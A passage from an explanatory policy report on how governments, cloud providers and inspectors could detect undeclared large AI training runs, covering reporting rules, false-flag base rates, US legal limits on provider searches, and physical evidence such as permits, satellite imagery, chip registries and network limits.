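- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
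- check the information again each time the customer used that much computing
- keep records of the IP addresses used and the time of each access
- keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training and models promptly

This was close to the scheme Egan and Heim had proposed a year earlier, including the question of who was paying. The bill didn't require operators to send regular reports, so the attorney general would have needed a reason to ask. It also defined a computing cluster using the federal order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, which could have left the same gap for a cluster of 32,500 H100s.

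Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, and argued that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California passed a year later, left out SB 1047's duties for cluster operators.

### Who must report what

The last three rows describe measures that aren't in force.

| Measure | Who reports | What | To whom | When |
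|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, leasing limit | Chip supplier, or the data centre's owner or operator if the use changes | Licence application to provide more than 12 million TPP to listed companies | BIS | Before the sale or change of use; existing leases need a licence by 17 February 2027 |
| US remote-access rule, five countries | Chip supplier | Products sent to companies with US headquarters or a US parent | BIS | Monthly |
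| US remote-access rule, recommender exemption | Exporter | Computing used only for recommender systems | BIS | When relying on the exemption |
| EU AI Act | Model developer | A model that has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Serious safety incidents; risk summaries from large developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents; normally every three months for summaries |
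| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Developers, and owners of large clusters | Runs above 10²⁶ operations; location and power of clusters | Commerce Department | Quarterly, under the 2024 proposal |
| January 2024 US proposal, apparently never adopted | US cloud provider | Foreign customers' large training runs | Commerce Department | 15 days |
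| California SB 1047, vetoed | Operator of a computing cluster | Records of customers able to train a covered model | State attorney general | On request |

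## From a flag to an audit

The leading cloud providers may have no set procedure for responding when they suspect a customer of hiding a training run, since Lu found no public sign that they look into the details of the models their customers train. They do have procedures for fraud and misuse, and most of the steps below extend those.

### From suspicion to a report

The provider first rules out simple explanations, such as a billing error that counted the same servers twice or a thief using the customer's account. Providers already look for both because both can cost them money.

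If the customer did order the GPUs, the provider compares the usage with the contract. If the customer rented them to run a chatbot, the load should rise and fall with user activity, so a month of steady full load would need an explanation. Nscale's lender required it to do a version of this check by watching for anomalies in ByteDance's use of Nscale's chips. Checking usage against a stated purpose is still a proposal as a general practice.

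Next, the provider asks the customer to explain the usage. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) points out that providers can see when a customer uses a lot of computing, but would probably have to rely on the customer to explain how it trains and tests its models. The customer can lie, but a false written answer may breach the contract, which would give the provider grounds to act even if the training itself was allowed.

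The question also warns the customer, who might then move the work elsewhere. US banks have a similar problem when they file a suspicious activity report (SAR) to tell the government about a transaction that may involve a crime, because they mustn't reveal that they have filed one. In September 2026, five federal agencies clarified that a bank may still ask about a transaction's purpose or the source of the money, according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties*. They also said it may explain that it restricted an account because of suspicious activity. A cloud provider could likewise ask what a job is for without mentioning a report.

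If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the provider can inspect its logs to see which servers worked together, who signed in and when the job wrote large files to storage. Amazon's acceptable use policy lets it investigate suspected violations. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider might find activity typical of a training run but not learn what the model was for.

The provider can then restrict or close the account. Providers already do this when customers break their terms, though undeclared training may not break them. Mistakenly pausing 10,000 H100s for a day would waste about $660,000 of computing at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. Closing an innocent customer's account would be worse, because after a pause the customer could at least resume from its last checkpoint.

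The last step is a report to an authority. Providers already hand over records when the law compels them to. Microsoft, for example, answers only valid legal demands such as subpoenas and court orders. Reporting a training run without such a demand would be new, but US law already requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they discover.

| Step | What providers do today | What is still a proposal |
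|---|---|---|
| Rule out errors and stolen accounts | Routine | – |
| Compare usage with the contract | Measure usage for billing | Check it against the stated purpose |
| Ask the customer | Ask before granting large quotas | Ask about suspected hidden training |
| Inspect logs | Monitor security and performance | Look for signs of training |
| Restrict service | Act on breaches of their terms | Act on undeclared training |
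| Report | Answer legal demands | Report suspected training unprompted |

### Why most flags would be wrong

How far a provider should go down this list depends on how likely the flag is to be right. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. Suppose a provider runs it on 100,000 jobs that customers have declared as something else, and one in 1,000 is really training. The classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 hidden training jobs and about 3,057 of the 99,900 honest ones:

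99 / (99 + 3,057) ≈ 3%

About 97 of every 100 flags would be wrong, because other jobs outnumber hidden training jobs by 999 to 1. Catching every hidden training job would barely change that share, but reducing false alarms would lower it much more. A provider can reduce false alarms without retraining the classifier by requiring a higher estimated probability of training before it raises a flag. The study doesn't report results for such a setting, but suppose it caught only 90% of hidden training jobs and wrongly flagged 0.3% of other jobs. About 23% of the flags would then be correct.

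Other evidence about the customer also helps. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs belong to customers with enough GPUs to reach a reporting threshold, and that 10 of those 1,000 are hidden training. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of warning signs, that a sign of concealed ownership appears in 80% of the hidden jobs and 20% of the honest ones.

| Jobs the provider checks | Jobs | Hidden training | Flags | Share of flags that are correct |
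|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 3,156 | 3% |
| Those of customers with large contracts | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Large contracts with a sign of concealed ownership | 206 | 8 | 14 | 57% |

A small team could investigate 40 flags but not 3,156. Looking only at large contracts also loses little, because the other 90 hidden jobs belong to customers too small to reach the threshold. Relying on the ownership sign has a bigger drawback, since the provider would miss two of the 10 jobs that matter.

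Repeated readings of the same job are much weaker evidence than they seem. If each reading were independent, a second flag would raise the chance of training from 3% to 51%, and a third would raise it to 97%. But a classifier usually mistakes a job for training because of how that job works, so it will probably make the same mistake 30 seconds later. When Kimpson tested a rebuilt classifier on prefill, it labelled every window as training. A server that did nothing but prefill could produce 2,880 such flags a day, which together would be no stronger evidence than a single flag. A provider would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the traffic between the customer's servers.

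The published error rates also apply to 30-second windows, while the calculation above treats them as rates for whole jobs. A provider that flagged a job whenever any one window looked like training would have a false alarm rate far above 3.06%. The provider would need to choose a rule for combining the results from a job's windows and measure that rule's error rate on complete jobs from its own customers.

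### Auditing the provider

So far, the provider has been the investigator. But a provider might hide a customer's run, or its own. An auditor could check by comparing the GPU time a data centre had available with the time the provider can account for. Take an invented provider with 10,000 H100s over a 30-day month, or 720 hours:

| | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 10,000 × 720 | 7.2 million |
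| Billed to customers | −5.9 million |
| Under maintenance | −0.4 million |
| Idle | −0.5 million |
| Unexplained | 0.4 million |

The unexplained time is 5.6% of the total, equivalent to about 556 GPUs running all month. At 40% utilisation, those GPUs could perform about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP that month, and would need about a year and a half to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap alone wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a model, because unlogged failures, free trials or sloppy records could also explain it.

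The auditor would also have to test the other rows. If the provider had invented all the maintenance and idle time, the GPU-hours available for a hidden run would rise from 0.4 million to 1.3 million. The audit would therefore need:

- serial numbers and purchase records for every GPU, with the dates when it entered and left service
- the scheduler's record of which job had each GPU and when
- invoices, matched to payments from real customers
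- repair records
- power readings for GPUs that the provider lists as idle

Invoices alone aren't enough, because a provider could run its own training on GPUs that a customer had reserved but left idle, and the hours would still appear as billed. Comparing the invoices with scheduler records and power readings could expose this.

Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company shouldn't be able to escape oversight by calling its computing "internal" or by not listing itself as a customer. Under that principle, the provider would record its own jobs as if another company had ordered them, listing the responsible team, purpose and total GPU-hours. Any internal training left out of the record would add to the unexplained time, unless the provider falsified another row.

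The same percentage matters more at a larger provider. With 500,000 H100s, 5.6% of a month's GPU-hours could produce about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the EU threshold. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within that month, the auditor would have to reduce the unexplained share below 2%. If the provider could spread the run over three months, the limit would be about 0.65% a month, which would require very accurate records.

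Auditing a provider for hidden training in this way is still a proposal, and nobody has shown how far a large commercial cloud could reduce the unexplained share.

### Confidentiality, encryption and lost business

Even law-abiding customers have good reasons to object. A record of how many GPUs a company used, and for how long, could help a competitor predict when the company would release its next model. When the US government proposed reports on foreign customers in 2024, a group of French AI experts told President Emmanuel Macron that the plan raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance", according to Allison and Triolo.

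Heim and colleagues reply that monitoring would cover only a few corporate customers, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect information about people, with fewer limits on information about companies. Their reply addresses concerns about personal privacy better than concerns about trade secrets. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had notified its government. This would keep most commercial details from foreign officials, and a provider that recognised a large run could still notice if the developer had not notified its government.

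Encryption limits what a provider can learn by any method. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys, and all sell confidential computing, which shields data from the provider even while a job is running. The provider can still see how many GPUs the customer rented, but if its classifier flags a job, it can't inspect the job to see whether the classifier was right. Lu suggests that future chips might help by letting customers prove how much computing they used, and where, without revealing anything else.

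A strict provider might also lose customers to a less strict one. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. They also warn that monitoring could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

Agreement between countries would be the best answer, but it may be slow. Allison and Triolo compare the problem to US controls on chip-making equipment, which the US introduced alone in 2022 before struggling to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to join. The US can act alone to some extent, because the November 2026 rule applies to foreign data centres through the chips they use. A customer that left an American provider for a Norwegian one wouldn't necessarily escape the rule.

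### When a provider searches for the government

In the United States, monitoring could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can search its own systems and give the results to the police. But if it searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent, and the amendment then applies. Courts use several tests to decide this, most of which consider the company's motives.

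Lu applies these tests to cloud providers using cases about child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google wasn't a government agent when it scanned files for such material, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. For the same reason, a duty to report training runs that a provider already knew about probably wouldn't make the provider a government agent. A duty to search every customer's jobs for hidden training would be more likely to, especially if the provider had to read encrypted data.

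A provider could argue that it had its own reasons for searching, such as enforcing its terms. Courts have accepted thin evidence of this. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had "an independent business purpose". But a cloud provider would have trouble showing that it was acting for itself if it had never examined customers' training before a law required it to.

The government also needs a warrant to go further than the private search did. Appeals courts disagree about what this means for automated flags. Two have ruled that investigators went too far by viewing material that no employee had looked at first, while two others allowed investigators to open flagged files. A provider would therefore be safer if its staff reviewed flags before reporting them, and the false-alarm rate is a good reason to do that anyway.

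### Are usage records private?

Under the US third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied it in 1979 to the phone numbers a person had dialled. Lu expects courts to treat a customer's compute purchases and usage logs the same way, but to protect encrypted content.

Lu's article predates *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine. Police investigating a robbery had asked Google for location data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union. Google first supplied anonymous data and later identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that obtaining his location data was a search, even though Google held the data and the police wanted it for only a short period.

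In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) draw two questions from the decision: how sensitive is the information, and did the customer share it because they wanted the company to use it? GPU-hours reveal little about anyone's private life, and customers expect the provider to use them for billing. The Court also contrasted location data with bank records, which are more like a cloud bill. Lu's conclusion about billing records therefore probably still holds. It is less clear how the decision applies to detailed power readings, because customers don't provide them for the company to study.

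Chatrie could matter more if a regulator has no particular suspect. Asking a provider for every customer whose usage resembles training is a bit like asking Google for every phone near a robbery. Withholding the names at first might not help, since Google did that too. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* predicts that the decision will give businesses stronger grounds to resist broad demands for digital records. A request for one company's GPU-hours during a particular period would be easier to defend.

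A provider might try to avoid these problems by getting the customer's consent in its terms of service. Courts disagree about how much that achieves. One found that a Microsoft customer had consented to a search of his OneDrive files by accepting terms that let the company access them to enforce its rules. But in *United States v. Warshak*, an appeals court held that customers could expect their emails to be private even though the provider's terms let it access them. Another court asked whether the terms had clearly warned users that the company would help the police.

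According to Lu, none of the three largest cloud providers tells customers in its terms that it will monitor their content for law enforcement. A provider that wanted to rely on consent would need to state this plainly. It might have a stronger case for consent than an email company, because a business that signs a contract for thousands of GPUs has probably read it.

Clear terms wouldn't settle whether the government could make a provider break its own encryption. Lu argues that such an order would violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to write code that contradicts its promises to customers. Apple raised this issue in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to bypass an iPhone's security. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never decided the question.

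### What bank reports suggest

US banks already report suspicious customers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2024 fiscal year, about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). They also filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports, which are automatic for large cash transactions. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives 4.8 million SARs for the following year.

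Investigators often use these reports. *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, checked 94% of their cases against Bank Secrecy Act data, and that nearly 80% of their investigations had a main subject linked to a suspicious activity report (SAR). These are the agency's own figures, and they don't show how many investigations started with a report or would have failed without one.

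They also don't show how many reports were useful. RegReport (2024) cites FinCEN's figure that about 15.4% of active FBI investigations in fiscal 2023 were directly linked to SARs or currency reports. The investigations and related work it describes involved 21,927 SARs, less than 0.5% of the number filed the following year. The share of useful reports could be much higher, since other agencies use them too and a report may become useful years later, but most reports in a system this large may still never help anyone.

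Part of the problem is what banks write in their suspicious activity reports. In Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), a former IRS investigator recalls that many reports described unusual but lawful behaviour and left out information investigators needed. A current IRS official says the most useful reports explain why the bank was suspicious and include a timeline, the customer's answers and links to other accounts.

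Compute reporting could avoid producing more reports than officials can read. In the invented example above, checking only large contracts left 40 flags, few enough for officials to read each one. A provider that had already questioned the customer and checked its logs could also explain its suspicion much better than one that only forwarded an alert.

But Lu distinguishes objective measurements, such as a currency report, from subjective assessments, such as a SAR. An automatic report of GPU-hours above a threshold would be like a currency report, and probably lawful. A SAR is valuable because it contains the bank's judgement, and courts might apply a stricter free-speech test to a law that made cloud providers judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously. A government could reduce that risk by requiring providers to report only the facts and having its own investigators interpret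 them.

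## Training on hardware the developer owns

Reports from cloud providers don't cover a developer that trains on its own machines. Most leading developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but some of the largest do. Epoch AI lists Meta as both the owner and the user of its Prometheus data centre in Ohio, and lists Alibaba the same way for its data centre at Zhangbei in China.

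When a developer trains on its own hardware, no outside company bills it for GPU-hours or relies on its usage records being accurate. Once the developer has bought its GPUs, an extra training run adds little to its spending beyond electricity. The developer also controls the counters and power meters, and could falsify the readings. If a government runs the data centre, or protects the company that does, local authorities may help hide the run.

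An investigator can look for things that are hard to hide, such as money, chips, buildings and power supplies, or install instruments that the operator can't alter.

### Money and chips

Company accounts show how much a developer invests in buildings and equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database puts the cost of a data centre at about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, which is the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling. Of that, $26 million goes on servers and networking, and the rest on land, buildings and utilities. But accounts usually combine many sites and purposes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. A billion-dollar cluster would be hard to pick out of totals that large.

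Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips each maker has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides those chips among owners and puts the remainder in an "Other" group, which it doesn't fully break down.

A company that designs chips for its own use is harder to track. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips mainly from the size of two data centres. These held about 1.3 million of the chips in January 2026, perhaps half the total. But Epoch AI's estimates of which chips a data centre contains are often based on chip-ownership figures, so agreement between the two sets of estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks.

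Smuggling leaves a bigger gap in chip ownership data. The US think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese totals. Since 32,500 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, the smuggled chips might be enough for several clusters of that size, if anyone could gather them in one place.

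Rahman recommended a chip registry, which could replace these estimates with a list of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could then compare the list with the machines in a data centre and investigate any chips that were missing or unlisted. The registry would work only for chips whose makers and owners took part, and it wouldn't show what any chip was computing.

### Permits, power and satellite images

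A large data centre needs electricity, cooling and backup power, all of which leave evidence outside the building. In the US, backup diesel generators normally need air-quality permits, and the permit documents list their number and capacity. Epoch AI uses that capacity as a guide to the site's peak power demand, though the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at full load. Some local governments don't publish permits, and construction may not follow the plans.

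Grid operators also announce some large new connections, but a site that generates its own electricity might not appear in those announcements. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi so that it could power its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis quickly. Turbines are still visible from above, and in the US they also need air-quality permits.

On satellite images, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. It then estimates the site's power from the type of cooling unit and the number and size of the fans:

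IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. For one building in Google's Omaha data centre, the model gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts for the total cooling capacity of seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook another type of cooler for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Overall, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

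Images can also show when a site starts running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where coloured smears from moving fans and vapour above the cooling towers suggested that buildings were operating. Land clearing began there in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so observers had about 20 months' warning. Colossus 2, which started with an existing building, took less than eight months from land clearing to its first working cluster.

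*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recounts Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's 2024 argument that the number, type and power consumption of chips are difficult to determine from satellite images. FAS agrees that the images don't show the chips, but argues that they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's Omaha result supports FAS on capacity, but Heim and Pilz's objection still applies to how a company uses the chips.

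Public tracking is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10–20%. Coverage of China is weaker, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

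### From megawatts to GPUs

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the number of GPUs from the outside. In June 2026, the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power. A stock-market filing by its owner, SpaceX, gave 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 GPUs, or about 1.91 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 2.18 kilowatts:

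850,000 kW / 2.18 kW ≈ 390,000 GPUs

If the power estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4, the number could be from 280,000 to 550,000. SpaceX reported at least 440,000 in its filing, which is within that range.

The chip type matters as much as the power when estimating a data center's computing capacity. Horinger has about 170 megawatts of IT power and as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's final June estimate for Colossus 2 was 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is about 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt. An observer who knew the exact power but guessed the wrong chip could be off by that much.

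At 40% utilisation, 390,000 GPUs with the B200's 16-bit speed could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a little over three days, or about 110 such runs a year. A single hidden run would use less than 1% of the site's annual capacity, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

Observers also can't infer much about how a site is used from its capacity. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centres typically consume an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site can also run many jobs at once for different users. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) all use Colossus 2, so even an exact count of its GPUs wouldn't show which company, if any, was training a model.

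### Inspecting an operator that may be cheating

To find out how an operator uses its GPUs, an inspector needs access to the data centre or to people who know what happens there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in two. The inspector first checks that the operator's declared work is genuine and follows the rules, then looks for undeclared work in known and hidden data centres. An operator trying to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of known sites wouldn't help if the operator could easily hide another one.

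Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, designed to detect states as well as companies using thousands of advanced chips over several months. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

The first layer uses security features in the chips. Secure boot checks a chip's software before it starts, and a chip running trustworthy software could log its work for confidential analysis. Some versions of these features are already common in cybersecurity, but here they would have to resist the chip's owner, who can take the hardware apart. Baker and colleagues say that this layer still needs better tamper-proofing, a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and a reliable way to prove what code the chip ran. Operators might have to replace insecure chips already in use.

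Separate monitoring devices could work with existing chips. A network tap copies the data passing between chips for a trusted computer to compare with the declared work, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. Inspectors could also use sensors, such as the power probes tested on single GPUs, to check whether the declared jobs account for all of a site's computing. They would then rerun parts of those jobs on a trusted cluster to confirm that the jobs were genuine.

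This kind of accounting depends on knowing how efficiently a job should run. Suppose an operator claims 30% utilisation for a job that could reach 40%. The job needs only three-quarters of the declared time, which leaves a quarter of the GPU time for hidden work. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best achievable utilisation, and the corresponding power use, among the unsolved problems. Inspectors would also need tamper-proof server enclosures and trusted clusters that both sides could guard.

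The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which all rely on people. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start soonest. They could give employees a protected, non-public way to report a violation, and a reason to use it. Their value depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are to the operator. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% with 10 people, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. These odds are probably too high, because an operator would choose people it trusted. A hidden data centre needs builders, suppliers and technicians, but a hidden run inside a declared data centre might need only a small team.

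Baker and colleagues based their proposals on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials. They expect that operators could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until the missing technology advances substantially. They call for pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the systems before states rely on them.

### Limiting the connections between GPUs

Two teams, Ulyssean and Amodo, have since built prototype network taps, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026). Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler idea, limiting how much data can pass between groups of GPUs. Each group could still run a finished model, but the groups couldn't efficiently train one together.

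The limit works because GPUs exchange updates during training. For a model with 671 billion parameters and one step every ten seconds, each group would have to exchange more than 100 gigabytes a second. A group that only answers users' questions might need about one megabyte a second, because it doesn't have to coordinate with the others.

The experiment used two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes a second between the servers, compared with about 10 kilobytes for text inference and up to 700 kilobytes for image generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of one megabyte a second. Loading a model onto the servers briefly exceeded this limit, so a working system would need an exception for loading. One training method designed to send much less data also exceeded the limit.

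Their software is easy to fool because it runs on the operator's own machines. Amodo has tested a version of the limit that runs on separate network processors, which may be easier to secure. The limit may also fail to stop reinforcement learning, because much of it is inference and may not need the traffic that the limit blocks.

The limit also wouldn't stop training inside a single group. At 40% utilisation, a group of 72 B200s could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, a twentieth of the EU threshold. Larger groups would allow larger hidden runs, so group size matters as well as connection speed.

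### How small a run could escape notice

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 14,300 B200s. At 2.18 kilowatts each, they need about 31 megawatts of IT power, and a site that size would cost about $1.2 billion at Epoch AI's average. A developer therefore wouldn't need one of the world's largest data centres to pass California's threshold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually includes only sites of about 100 megawatts or more, though Epoch AI tracks some smaller ones, especially outside the US.

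Cankaya (2024), in *Are you secretly training AI?*, argued that a developer might hide any one physical sign of training, but that combining signs from heat, power and networks would make large-scale detection feasible. The argument is theoretical, with no test data. Permits, satellite images and chip sales mainly measure capacity, so even if all three were consistent, an investigator would still need internal evidence to show that a model had been trained.

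| Evidence | Smallest operation it could plausibly notice | Support for that figure |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | A cluster that is large compared with the company's other spending | No tested figure |
| Chip sales and customs records | Probably many thousands of chips | No tested figure |
| Chip registry | A few missing or unlisted chips, if inspectors count them | No tested figure |
| Building and power permits | One large building with its own generators | No tested figure |
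| Grid demand | A site large enough to need its own major connection | No tested figure |
| Satellite and thermal images | A site of roughly 50–100 megawatts, or smaller if its location is known | Researchers' working limits, not a detection test |
| Security features in chips | Possibly a few chips | No tested figure |
| Network taps | Possibly a few chips | Prototypes exist, but no tested figure |
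| Power sensors used to account for a whole site | Thousands of chips over several months | Design goal; no tested figure for a whole site |
| Limits on connections | Training spread across two or more groups of GPUs | Tested on four GPUs |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Depends on how many people know | No tested figure |
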